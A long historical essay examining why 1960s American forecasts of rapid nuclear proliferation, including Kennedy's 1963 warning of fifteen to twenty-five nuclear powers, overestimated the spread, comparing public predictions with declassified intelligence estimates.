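# Failed 1960s Forecasts of Rapid Nuclear Proliferation

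## What did it take to become a nuclear power in the early 1960s?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not yet have them. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, many American officials and outside experts expected the weapons to spread quickly to many states. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The forecasters knew in outline how a state gets a bomb and could see the ingredients spreading from year to year, so ignorance of the technology does not explain why they overestimated.

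Four states had tested a nuclear weapon when Kennedy spoke: the United States in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949, Britain in October 1952 and France in February 1960. The United States had also dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. An American intelligence report of 1949 had given mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet test, according to Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, in the magazine Asterisk. The early test suggested that the technical obstacles were lower than people had thought. When only three states had the bomb, officials in Washington worried about a "fourth country problem". After the French test, this became the "Nth country problem" because nobody could foresee how many more nuclear states there would be, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*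 (2005), a collection of declassified documents.

From 1957, the US intelligence agencies set out their expectations roughly every year in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is a formal forecast for the president and other policymakers that gives the agencies' agreed view and records any disagreements. In the 1960s, the Board of National Estimates, a CIA group that drew many of its members from Ivy League faculties, drafted the estimates. An interagency committee reviewed them, and any agency could dissent from all or part of an estimate. Sherman Kent, the historian who chaired the board from 1952 to 1967, wrote, "Estimating is what you do when you do not know" (*Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, 1994). The National Intelligence Council now produces the estimates, according to Knight's encyclopedia entry, *National Intelligence Estimate*.

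The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (28 June 1963) is the document closest to Kennedy's warning, and a good guide to what informed people in Washington believed a bomb required. The State and Defense Departments, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Security Agency all took part in preparing it. The State Department's intelligence office dissented on one point, whether a nuclear-armed China would come to think the United States less willing to intervene in Asia.

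### The parts of a weapons programme

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This fissile material is the hardest part to obtain, and a state can produce it in two ways. It can run uranium fuel in a reactor, which converts a little of the uranium into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium from the used fuel in a chemical separation plant. Or it can use an enrichment plant to raise uranium's share of the isotope uranium-235, which is less than one per cent in natural uranium and must be much higher in a bomb.

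In 1963, enriching uranium required a very large and expensive factory. France was building one at Pierrelatte, and the American analysts thought the French might have to ask West German scientists for help. A newcomer was more likely to try plutonium, which the CIA estimate describes as "a well marked trail". The analysts added that, in its early stages, this route was almost indistinguishable from a purely peaceful programme.

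Once a state had the material, it still needed a design that worked, and for most states that meant a test. The reliability of an untested weapon would be uncertain unless another power had supplied the detailed plans of a tested one. The analysts therefore thought it unlikely that any country would stockpile bombs of its own design without testing them first, "except under the most unusual and pressing circumstances". Some candidates had no suitable place to test above ground and could test underground instead, but this cost more, took longer and yielded poorer measurements.

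A nuclear power also needed a way to deliver the bomb. With enough fissile material, most countries could build a bomb for aircraft about a year after their first test, though it would weigh some 5,000 to 10,000 pounds. Making it small enough for a missile would take much longer. Fielding the bombers could also take years. France still had no bomber force in service more than three years after its first test, and the analysts expected it to have a token capability by the end of 1963 and the full fifty aircraft no earlier than the end of 1966.

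A middling industrial country could do all of this. The agencies estimated that a minimal programme, producing one or two small weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion. A country without a substantial technological base could not do it without a great deal of foreign help, however much it spent.

### Reactors, technicians and uranium

Uranium, technicians and reactors had once been scarce but were becoming common. Natural uranium, formerly under tight control, was now much easier to obtain. Any interested government could find technicians at home or abroad. The states without nuclear weapons had more than a hundred reactors between them, either operating or under construction.

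Those hundred reactors were less of a danger than the number suggests, because most were research reactors. *The nuclear nation and the German question*, an essay on an American plan to put a reactor in West Berlin, gives their output as anything from a tenth of a watt to 20 megawatts, compared with some 3,000 megawatts for an average commercial plant. Scientists use them to test materials, train staff and make isotopes for medicine and industry. West Germany had eleven small reactors in 1963 and, as far as the CIA could tell, made plutonium only in laboratory quantities. Still, many research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can itself be used in a bomb, and even the smallest reactor gives a country people who know how to operate one.

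India had a larger, 40-megawatt research reactor, supplied by Canada, that could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium came from the United States under safeguards, which required India to account for the material and let the supplier inspect it. But India would soon make enough heavy water of its own and have uranium free of safeguards, and it was building a plant to separate plutonium. According to the CIA estimate, India would need about two years to free itself from outside controls and another two or three to produce a first device. No Indian government had decided to do this, and each of these steps could pass as part of a civil energy programme.

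### Atoms for Peace

Much of the equipment and know-how that was spreading came from the United States. A 1946 law had closed the whole American nuclear programme to outsiders, and the government had set about buying up the world's uranium and thorium. President Dwight D. Eisenhower changed course in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The speech gave the policy its name, Atoms for Peace. In August 1954 the United States revised its law so that American companies could export nuclear technology and materials to countries that promised not to make weapons with them.

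The United States promoted nuclear technology abroad largely for Cold War reasons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, American officials saw that Moscow would soon be able to offer reactors to other countries, and they feared a Soviet propaganda victory in the developing world. In response, the United States opened a school for foreign scientists at Argonne, one of its nuclear laboratories, declassified hundreds of studies and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. Nearly two million Indians visited an American exhibit with a thirty-foot-high reactor diagram at the New Delhi trade fair in late 1955. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had no nuclear programmes before the campaign.

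In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned a State Department official that without effective international controls even a country like India would start making nuclear weapons once it had plutonium. American export rules ordinarily required buyers to send used fuel to American plants for processing and to accept inspection. The Arms Control Association article finds that Washington enforced these rules loosely and that other suppliers were looser still. It names Israel, India and Pakistan as countries that diverted American help to military use. It also credits Atoms for Peace with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the idea of safeguards, both of which later helped to catch or stop other programmes.

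Researchers disagree about how much the policy added to the number of states able to build a bomb. In 1966 the defence writer Leonard Beaton called the policy "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history", and by the 2000s most specialists had come to a similar view. The statistical findings are mixed, as Hymans (2011) describes in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. Matthew Fuhrmann found that even routine civil cooperation had, on average, contributed to proliferation. Matthew Kroenig attributed that effect only to transfers of sensitive technology, such as plants for reprocessing fuel. Philipp Bleek's models supported neither finding, and in some of them states that received civil help were less likely to acquire weapons, a result Bleek himself distrusted. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) reports that states with nuclear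 energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. These correlations could mislead in either direction, since a government that wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help and a supplier has a reason to refuse a government it suspects.

Hymans argues that foreign help can weaken a weapons programme, whereas most analysts assume that the recipient gains whatever the supplier gives. A weapons programme needs scientists who will spend years on secret work, and scientists with foreign training and foreign friends can argue back or leave. His case is Yugoslavia, which took generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe at a time when controls were minimal. Its scientists' ties abroad made them harder for the regime to command, and on his account this hastened the collapse of the programme. The case shows that counting reactors and trained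 physicists can overstate what a government is able to do with them, though one country cannot show that the effect was common.

### Capability and intent

Forecasters distinguish capability, the technical and financial means to build a weapon within a stated time, from intent, a government's decision to build one. In 1963 Canada had the capability but not the intent. It mined more uranium than any Western country except the United States, had three reactors producing significant quantities of plutonium, and lacked only a separation plant and the design work. According to the CIA estimate, Canada was staying out "by choice", with all its political parties in agreement. Egypt, then the United Arab Republic, had a strong motive that would grow stronger if Israel exploded a device, but it was so short of nearly everything else that the analysts gave it no chance of building a bomb on its own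 for at least a decade.

American agencies wrote that differences in political determination and strategic aims would probably matter more to the pace of proliferation than differences in wealth and skill. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, made less allowance for political choice. He wrote in March 1960 that no country had so far "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it had the physical ability. Asterisk quotes the line as typical of the time. Healey's claim rested on a handful of countries, and Canada was already an exception, since it had the ability but had not built a bomb.

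Capability is easier to observe than intention. Satellites and trade records can reveal a reactor, but a government may not yet know whether it wants a bomb. Sweden's government had several times indicated that it was about to decide on nuclear weapons, then postponed the decision. The agencies therefore gave their timings as "years after decision". Their estimate of four to five years for India started from a decision that India had not made and might never make. Without the words "after decision", the estimate becomes a forecast of an Indian bomb by 1968.

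### When does a state count as nuclear?

Scholars differ in how they divide the path from first considering a bomb to having a usable arsenal. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, label countries as exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons, and label all others "not interested". Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, later tested a forecasting model against these labels, treating them as the true record. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, distinguish only two stages, having a weapons programme and having weapons.

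Distinguishing four stages of becoming a nuclear power helps in judging the forecasts of the 1960s. A state explores when its officials or soldiers study the option and fund some of the research. It pursues a weapon once the government has decided to build one and work is under way. It tests when it explodes a device. It possesses weapons when it has bombs that its forces could use. Sweden, whose military ran a covert research programme in the 1950s and 1960s, was exploring. China in 1963 was pursuing. France had tested but barely possessed weapons, because its bombers had not yet arrived. The familiar figure of four nuclear powers in March 1963 is therefore a count of states that had tested.

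Not every state takes these steps in order. Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967, according to a history by Avner Cohen that the National Security Archive cites, but it had not announced a test. India exploded a device in 1974, called it peaceful, and took many more years to turn it into a weapon. Whether a 1975 list of nuclear powers includes India or Israel therefore depends on whether it counts open tests or usable bombs.

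## What did Kennedy and other public forecasters predict?

Kennedy's warning is the best-known forecast of the period, and later writers often state it more strongly than he did. He made it at a news conference on 21 March 1963, where reporters asked mostly about Cuba, a tax cut and a disputed contract for a fighter plane. In the official transcript, Kennedy's *The President's News Conference* (1963), the remark comes near the end, in reply to a reporter who asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests after years of failure and a stalemate in Geneva.

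Kennedy said that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed" but that he still hoped. The Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection the previous September, and the two sides were now arguing about the number of inspections. He said his government kept trying because he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975 fifteen or twenty. He described a world where nuclear weapons had spread throughout and peoples were unwilling to accept defeat. He saw "the possibility in the 1970's" that a president would face fifteen, twenty or twenty-five nations with such weapons, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard".

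### What the words commit him to

Kennedy's numbers are totals that include the four existing nuclear powers, as his phrase "instead of 4" shows. He was therefore speaking of six new nuclear powers by 1970, eleven to sixteen by 1975, and at most twenty-one at some point in the 1970s.

Kennedy also hedged, saying "may" with the first and last figures and introducing the largest range as a possibility. He gave no probabilities, named no countries and cited no study, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a secret memorandum on the subject five weeks earlier. Such a warning can be sensible even if the danger never arrives. Still, Kennedy said that the number haunted him, and he wanted his audience to take it seriously.

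The condition, "unless we are successful", referred to the test ban. According to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012), Kennedy had called for an end to testing since 1956 and believed that a ban would prevent other countries from obtaining nuclear weapons. Most newcomers needed a test, so a country that gave up testing would lose much of the value of building a bomb. Kennedy linked testing and proliferation again in two 1963 speeches collected in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). At American University in June, he said that a treaty would help the nuclear powers deal with "the further spread of nuclear arms". On 26 July, the day after negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty, he asked Americans to think what it would mean to have nuclear weapons "in so many hands".

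That treaty makes it hard to judge whether the warning was right. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because Moscow would not accept inspectors on its territory. Kennedy had still been bargaining over inspections in March, so he got only part of the agreement on which his forecast depended. The treaty also left out other measures against proliferation that he had proposed to the United Nations in September 1961, such as ending the production of fissile material for weapons and forbidding the nuclear powers to hand over control of weapons to other states. His forecast of fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975 can be compared with the outcome only if the treaty does not count as success, because he was describing what would happen if the negotiations failed.

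### How later writers changed it

Some early reports kept the condition. The Medford Mail Tribune (1963), an Oregon newspaper, printed it on 7 April in an article on why the president kept trying for a test ban after so many failures. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, a short entry, also includes the condition. It ties the remark to the slow pace of the talks and gives only the figure for 1970.

Later versions quote Kennedy more loosely. Robert Gard, a retired general who was once McNamara's executive assistant, replaces "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis when he quotes the sentence. He explains the test-ban context in his next paragraph, so an attentive reader can recover the meaning. Gard also places the range of fifteen to twenty-five in "a subsequent response", but in the transcript Kennedy gives both sets of figures in a single answer.

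Yusuf (2009) changes Kennedy's count in *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings Institution survey of sixty years of nuclear forecasts, writing that Kennedy predicted the world could see "15 to 25 new nuclear states" by the 1970s. Adding the four existing powers would make nineteen to twenty-nine, well above anything Kennedy said. Joseph Nye, the political scientist and former defence official, dropped both Kennedy's condition and his range. In *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* (The Jordan Times, 2025), he wrote that Kennedy had predicted "around 25 countries with nuclear weapons by the 1970s". Nye attributes the much lower actual number to steps governments took against proliferation. Kennedy's condition had also allowed for government action, though the only step he was discussing was the test ban.

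These changes all make Kennedy's forecast look worse. Twenty-five was the top of a range he called a possibility, and comparing it with today's nine nuclear-armed states leaves out the ten he gave for 1970.

### The bolder forecast of 1960

Kennedy had made a less guarded forecast two and a half years earlier, and it receives much less attention. On 13 October 1960, as a senator running for president, he debated Vice President Richard Nixon on television for the third time. Douglass Cater, a magazine journalist, asked about the prospects for nuclear disarmament (Kennedy, *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles*, 1960). Kennedy replied that new inventions, which he did not specify, suggested that ten, fifteen or twenty countries, including China, would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of the next presidential term in 1964.

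Kennedy's forecast was unconditional and unhedged, and its date was only four years away. He too attached a recommendation, calling for a new effort in January 1961 to reach agreement with Moscow. In his reply, Nixon objected to the charge that the Eisenhower administration had not tried hard enough but did not dispute the number.

It is unclear what Kennedy meant by the "capacity" that ten or twenty nations would have. In the preceding sentence he spoke of other powers that might "begin to possess a nuclear capacity", which sounds like weapons but could also be taken to mean the ability to make them. If he meant weapons, his forecast proved badly wrong within one presidential term, because China became only the fifth nuclear power when it tested in 1964. By March 1963 he had already moved his predicted date for ten nuclear powers from 1964 to 1970.

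### A count of capable countries

Two publications from early 1960 set out the kind of reasoning that Kennedy's short remarks left out. The first was *The Nth country problem and arms control*, a report for the National Planning Association, a policy group in Washington. Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser (1960) wrote the technical part, and a committee of the association added a statement. Yusuf considers the report the most systematic work of its time on the future spread of the bomb. It used indices of technical and industrial strength to judge which countries could make nuclear explosives, and sorted the countries into groups.

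The first group had twelve members: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. Each could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years with the resources it already had. France tested a bomb the month after the study appeared. Eight more countries could do the same if they found more scientists: Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland and Yugoslavia. The last six countries were Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Spain and South Africa.

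Accounts of the study differ on what those last six lacked. Denis Healey, then a Labour member of the British parliament, wrote in a summary within about two months of its publication that they would probably need industrial as well as scientific help. Yusuf writes that they had the technical capacity but not the money. Healey is probably more reliable, because Yusuf cites the study through a later chapter by one of its three authors. On either account the six were further from a bomb than the rest, so the study's main figure is twelve. The count reaches twenty-six only if more than half of the listed countries receive foreign help.

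The study made the bomb look affordable. *The Race Against the H-Bomb* (Healey, 1960) reports the study's estimate that a suitable country could produce its first two small weapons from scratch for $150 million, including the uranium mines and reactors. If the country already had the necessary 20 kilograms of plutonium from existing reactors, the cost might fall to $10 million. The $150 million figure is close to the CIA's 1963 estimate for a minimal programme. Neither figure covers the aircraft or missiles.

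A 1961 update to the study covered how the candidate countries could deliver nuclear weapons. It concluded that none of them could catch up with the superpowers but that all could manage a rudimentary force of aircraft. Yusuf points out that this implied a country would have a usable nuclear force as soon as it had the bomb. That was not true of France, whose bombers came years after its first nuclear test.

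Israel is missing from all three groups. It had a usable weapon by 1967, two years after the study's five-year window closed and well ahead of every country on the list except France and China. An index of industrial strength was poorly suited to identifying a small country with a strong motive and a foreign supplier. Healey noticed this gap and cited French help to Israel as an example of how a country could get a weapon sooner than the indices suggested.

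### Healey's chain reaction

Healey wrote his pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a British socialist association, just after the French test in the Sahara. He forecast that within ten years "over a score of countries" would be physically capable of making atomic weapons "if they think it politically worth while". He argued that there was no longer any scientific secret and that any country that could make a car and a wristwatch could handle the engineering. Fissile material was the expensive part, but power reactors would produce it as a by-product. More than forty countries had begun atomic power programmes, and perhaps half the countries in the world might start accumulating the raw material for weapons in the coming decade.

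Healey then moved from which countries could build a bomb to which ones might. He claimed that no country had yet held back once it was able to build one, and he described what he called a political chain reaction. Britain's example, followed by France, could lead West Germany, Italy and Belgium to make their own weapons within as little as five years. He thought it just as likely that the United States would give its European allies weapons outright. Countries in Africa and Asia would then see several European powers, some with imperial traditions, holding atomic weapons, and might feel a desperate need for their own. If any more Western countries built the bomb, Moscow could not keep refusing it to China. Once China had it, Japan, India and perhaps Indonesia "will have to follow suit".

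Most of these steps depend on an earlier one, so the whole sequence is less likely than its least likely step. Healey gave no probabilities, and he mostly wrote "could" and "may" until he reached Asia, where his wording became more definite. His next chapter also made the first step seem less likely. He doubted that any European state could afford a force that would deter the Soviet Union by itself, and he noted that Britain's planned missile, Blue Streak, might be obsolete before it entered service. A government that read the whole pamphlet could have found good reasons in it not to build a bomb.

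Like Kennedy, Healey was arguing for a policy. He wanted international control of armaments, and in his foreword he called stopping the spread of nuclear weapons the most urgent problem facing mankind.

### A forecast of restraint

Some public forecasters did not expect the weapons to spread quickly. In 1962, some months before Kennedy's news conference, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox published *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* with backing from the Institute for Strategic Studies in London. For each candidate country, they asked separately when it could have a bomb and whether it wanted one. Yusuf reproduces their table of ten countries. Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957. India and China would be able to by 1963–65, West Germany by 1965, Italy and Japan by 1966, Sweden by 1969, Switzerland by 1970, and Israel and Australia by 1971.

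Beaton and Maddox did not assume that every country able to build nuclear weapons would do so, an assumption that would have added ten nuclear powers by 1971. The Spectator's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962), an essay on their book, quotes their view that there was "nothing inevitable" about nuclear weapons, and reports that only China had shown an intention to build them. West Germany and Italy wanted a nuclear defence through their alliances. Canada and Japan were opposed to becoming nuclear powers, and in Sweden, Switzerland and Australia the opponents of a bomb were prevailing for the time being. India and Israel were officially against having one but were creating the option through their civil industries. Taken at face value, these positions pointed to five nuclear powers in 1975, the end of the period the book considered, with India and Israel as possible additions.

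The book also answered the two arguments Healey had used to infer that countries able to build a bomb would do so. Canada, which could build a bomb but chose not to, disproved the claim that every capable country would build one. The other argument was that each new bomb would lead more countries to build their own, but countries compete with particular rivals. A Chinese bomb would probably increase the demand for one in India but would have no such effect in Peru. Fear could also discourage a country from building a bomb. Some Swedes opposed a Swedish one because it might lead the Soviet Union to absorb Finland.

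The Spectator's reviewer accepted much of this for the coming decade, but added that nuclear weapons were already spreading more slowly than people had expected five years earlier. The reviewer wrote that civil nuclear power had been disappointing and that the superpowers were relying less exclusively on nuclear weapons. Britain had also failed to keep up in missiles and aircraft, which weakened the idea that a bomb made a middling power equal to a great one.

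But the reviewer did not believe that the restraint would last. The reviewer argued that every important weapon in history had spread to all the major powers, as artillery did after the Italian wars of the fifteenth century and air power did after 1918, and that the ingredients of a nuclear force were getting cheaper. The reviewer also thought that Beaton and Maddox had quietly lowered the goal from keeping other countries from becoming able to build the bomb to dissuading countries that had the ability from using it. That is a fair description of the change, but it is a weak objection if dissuasion works. The historical argument is harder to answer because it sets no date, and a country that abstains for thirty years may still build a bomb later.

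### Beaton in 1966

China's test in October 1964 darkened the public mood. Time's mid-1960s essay *Nuclear Proliferation* counted some sixteen non-nuclear states that already had the industry and technology for nuclear weapons, and estimated that India would need eighteen months to produce a bomb. Beaton returned to the subject with a short Penguin paperback, *Must the Bomb Spread?*. Alastair Buchan, director of the Institute for Strategic Studies, announced the book for January 1966 in a letter to the Spectator, *The Military Balance* (1965). He presented it as an answer to how near various countries were to producing their own weapons.

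According to Yusuf, Beaton now offered what may be the most pessimistic scenario of the Cold War. Eight more states could join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985: Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. Sixteen others, including Greece, Turkey, Indonesia and Mexico, could bring the number of potential nuclear states to thirty-two by 1995. The two lists and the five existing powers add up to only twenty-nine countries. The missing three are probably India, Israel and Japan, which were in the 1962 table but appear on neither list. If so, Beaton expected those three to join first.

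Four years earlier Beaton had described Canada as hostile to having the bomb and Sweden as leaning against it, so this looks like a complete reversal. The forecasts may differ partly because they addressed different questions. The 1962 book covered what governments intended to do up to 1975. The later figures run twenty years further, and Yusuf is inconsistent about what they measure. In his main text he writes that the eight "could potentially join the nuclear club", but in his note he lists them as states "predicted to go nuclear". Buchan's letter suggests a book about capability, meaning how close countries were to having the bomb.

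Beaton did not regard the outcome as settled, either; Yusuf acknowledges that Beaton thought arms control agreements could change it. Sherman (1967), in *Military and Scientific Affairs*, a review of the book, focuses on its remedies and does not mention the thirty-two. Beaton wanted a treaty under which the nuclear powers would not pass on weapons and the other states would not acquire them. He also wanted a general guarantee to protect those states against nuclear attack or blackmail, and controls on civil nuclear energy. Sherman expected the treaty to come first and thought the guarantee would be much harder to arrange.

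### The forecasts compared

Kennedy's 1963 totals are the only large ones in these forecasts that clearly refer to countries that would have nuclear weapons. The others either refer to countries able to build them or are ambiguous.

| Author | Date | Number | Target year | Capability or possession? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidon and colleagues | January 1960 | 12, including France; 8 more with extra scientists; 6 more with wider help | 1965 | Capability |
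| Healey | March 1960 | More than 20 | 1970 | Capability, with a chain reaction towards possession |
| Kennedy | October 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 | End of 1964 | Unclear ("nuclear capacity") |
| Beaton and Maddox | 1962 | 10 able to build a bomb; only China intending to | 1971 for ability; 1975 for intentions | Both, judged separately |
| Kennedy | March 1963 | 10; then 15 or 20; possibly up to 25, all including the existing 4 | 1970; 1975; the 1970s | Possession, "unless we are successful" |
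| Time | Mid-1960s | About 16 non-nuclear states | Already able | Capability |
| Beaton | 1966 | 8 more; then 32 potential nuclear states | 1975–85; 1995 | Unclear |

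## What did the secret US estimates say?

When Kennedy gave his warning, the government's secret forecasts were more modest than his. By 1960 the intelligence agencies thought that many countries could build a bomb but that few were likely to, and they still thought so in 1966, after China had tested one.

### The first estimates, 1957 to 1960

On 25 April 1957, W. Park Armstrong, the State Department's senior intelligence official, asked the CIA director, Allen Dulles, for a paper on the "fourth country problem". The agencies finished it on 18 June. State's analysts contributed regional studies of western Europe, the Soviet bloc, the Middle East, the Far East and Latin America, which are collected in the State Department's *Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957). According to the Wilson Center, these analysts thought early on that West Germany and even Sweden were likely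 to build nuclear weapons.

The agencies judged that up to ten countries could produce nuclear weapons on a small scale. They were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would have them within a decade, according to the National Security Archive. They gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb. They did not know that France had already made the basic decisions to build one. The prediction of "an increasing number" was a fairly safe one, since two or three new nuclear powers would have fulfilled it.

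The agencies dropped that prediction in July 1958, in an estimate that looked more closely at why governments might want a bomb. They were now more certain about France, thought China had probably begun a programme, and expected Israel to follow if it could get the materials. In 1957 they had thought new nuclear powers were unlikely to make a general war much more probable, but they now wrote that the spread of nuclear weapons would in most cases tend to increase the risk by widening local conflicts.

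The 1958 estimate still treated Sweden as a strong candidate. The economics counsellor at the US embassy in Stockholm thought it exaggerated Swedish potential, while the army attaché broadly agreed with it. The embassy's covering memo criticised its "flat statement" about the likelihood of a Swedish bomb if disarmament made no progress. In October the US Intelligence Board, which vetted the estimates, concluded that the agencies were not getting the information they needed. It found their sources on French plans inadequate, even though France was an American ally and the country most likely to become the next nuclear power.

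By 9 September 1960, France had tested a nuclear weapon, and US analysts thought China had "almost certainly" started a weapons programme. They thought Swedish, West German, Japanese and joint European programmes were all unlikely unless world or domestic politics changed. The CIA has removed every reference to Israel from the public copy of their estimate. Five weeks later, Kennedy made his bolder forecast in a debate with Nixon. As a senator, he may never have seen the estimate.

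### Able countries and likely ones

In September 1961 US intelligence agencies divided the countries that might build nuclear weapons into likely and unlikely candidates. Their paper, reprinted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), covered only the non-communist world and left China to separate estimates. The analysts first rated fourteen countries on uranium supply, nuclear research, nuclear power and industry, much as the National Planning Association's public study had done the year before. The ranking changed when they considered which governments would want to use these resources to build weapons.

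Canada had the highest ratings after France, but the analysts thought it unlikely to start a weapons programme. Israel and the Netherlands had identical ratings, with no uranium of their own, moderate research, only potential nuclear power and a small industrial base. The analysts considered the Netherlands an unlikely candidate but wrote that Israel might already have decided to build a bomb.

Israel stood out because it had hostile neighbours and French help, and was building a 26-megawatt reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. It had also tried to buy uranium ore from sellers who would not restrict its use. Because Israel's targets were close and poorly defended, French light bombers could deliver a weapon, whereas most European countries would need advanced missiles or aircraft to reach the Soviet Union. Israel's main difficulty was testing, because it had little room for tests and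 a test programme might use up plutonium as fast as the reactor made it. The analysts expected a first device in 1966–67.

The other unlikely candidates were Belgium, Norway, Switzerland, Australia and Italy. Even a minimal programme would strain the budgets of the smaller countries in this group. Some governments probably hoped to get nuclear weapons more cheaply from a major ally if they ever needed them. Norway and Canada also had strong domestic opposition to having them.

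The agencies judged that two more countries, Sweden and India, might decide in time to have usable weapons before 1971. Sweden was unlikely to decide before 1963, and its choice would depend partly on progress towards disarmament. India would probably decide to build weapons only if China both tested one and adopted a more aggressive foreign policy, and a decision would be more likely after Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru left office. West Germany would first seek a share in nuclear weapons through NATO, then through a joint European effort, and might be tempted to build its own only if both failed. The agencies described what might change a government's mind, which the public counts of capable countries had mostly left out.

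### McNamara's memorandum

On 12 February 1963, McNamara sent Kennedy a memorandum on the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), an article for the Naval Postgraduate School, includes a table from the memorandum. The table covers nineteen countries, including France, which had already tested and whose motivation McNamara rated high. The other eighteen are listed below, with the agencies' timings from 1961 and June 1963 for comparison. Single numbers and ranges are years until a first test.

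| Country | Agencies, September 1961 | McNamara, February 1963 | Motivation (McNamara) | Agencies, June 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not covered | 0–1 | High | Possibly as early as 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | 1–2 | Very low | 1–2 |
| Israel | In 1966–67 | 2–3 | Moderate to high | 2–3 |
| Sweden | 3–4 | 2–3 | Unclear | 2–3 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | 4–5 | Moderate | 4–5 |
| India | 5–6 | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | 4–5 |
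| Italy | 5–6 | 5–6 | Low | 5–6 |
| Japan | 5–6 | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | 5–6 |
| Egypt | Not within ten years on its own | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Not within ten years on its own |
| Brazil | Not covered | Over 10 | Low | No timing |
| Belgium, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Australia | No timing | Unclear | Low | No timing |
| East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland | Not covered | "USSR prohibits" | Unclear | No timing |

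McNamara's timings for the seven countries other than China are identical to those the agencies gave four months later, so both probably came from the same intelligence work. The agencies counted the years "after decision", but Lavoy's version of McNamara's table labels them only as years before a first test. Read literally, that label implies that Canada would test by early 1965 and Japan by early 1969, although McNamara rated both countries' motivation very low.

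Lavoy's article says McNamara expected that eight new states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. However, the table omits South Africa and lists Australia's timing as unclear and its motivation as low. The eight countries it gives definite timings of less than ten years include Canada and Italy instead. Lavoy also presumed that the CIA had deleted the names of his eight countries from the June 1963 estimate, but the released text lists the same eight as the table.

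McNamara may have listed the countries he thought might act, while the table also covered ability. That could explain why Canada is missing from Lavoy's list, but not why South Africa is included, since the table lists no timing or motivation for South Africa. The table is the safer guide because its figures match the agencies' figures, though confirming which eight countries McNamara named would require the memorandum's wording.

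According to Lavoy, McNamara also told Kennedy that a bomb might later cost only a half to a fifth as much, and that many more countries could then build them soon after 1973. The memorandum's suggestion that there could be many nuclear powers therefore depended on a fall in costs that had not yet happened.

### The June 1963 estimate

The agencies completed their next estimate on 28 June 1963, three months after Kennedy's news conference. In March 2026, the CIA released a less redacted version of it in response to a request from John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents. This version includes a passage on rumours that France had asked West Germany for money for its nuclear programme. The agencies could neither confirm the rumours nor rule them out. Some of the material on Israel is still secret.

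The main forecasts were public before 2026. *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (Burr, 2012) describes an earlier release, which showed that the agencies expected Israel to try to build a weapon. The new version confirms the forecasts and makes the reasoning for each country easier to follow.

The agencies named eight countries, besides France and the three older nuclear powers, that had the physical and financial resources to build and deliver nuclear weapons within ten years. They were China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. All but China had appeared in the 1961 timetable. The agencies judged that only China had started a weapons programme, although the CIA text adds that the Israelis would probably try to make a weapon in the next several years "unless deterred by outside pressure".

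Photographs of China had shown a closely guarded site with what the analysts took to be a small reactor and a plant for separating plutonium. If the reactor had started up in early 1962 and nothing had gone wrong since, China could test in early 1964. The analysts thought late 1964 or later was more likely. China tested in October 1964, though with uranium rather than plutonium. The analysts expected China to have its first usable weapon about two years after a test. China had about fifteen antiquated bombers and two newer jets to carry it.

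The analysts expected the others to show restraint, for different reasons. They thought India was unlikely to authorise a bomb while Nehru remained in power, even though a border war with China had convinced most Indians that China was a danger. They thought Japan was so reluctant that a programme was unlikely throughout the decade. Two of Italy's three large reactors needed enriched fuel, which suppliers sold only under safeguards. The third ran on natural uranium and could have supplied a weapons programme if Italy had imported the uranium. But the analysts saw no sign that Italians wanted such a programme, and voters had just moved to the left.

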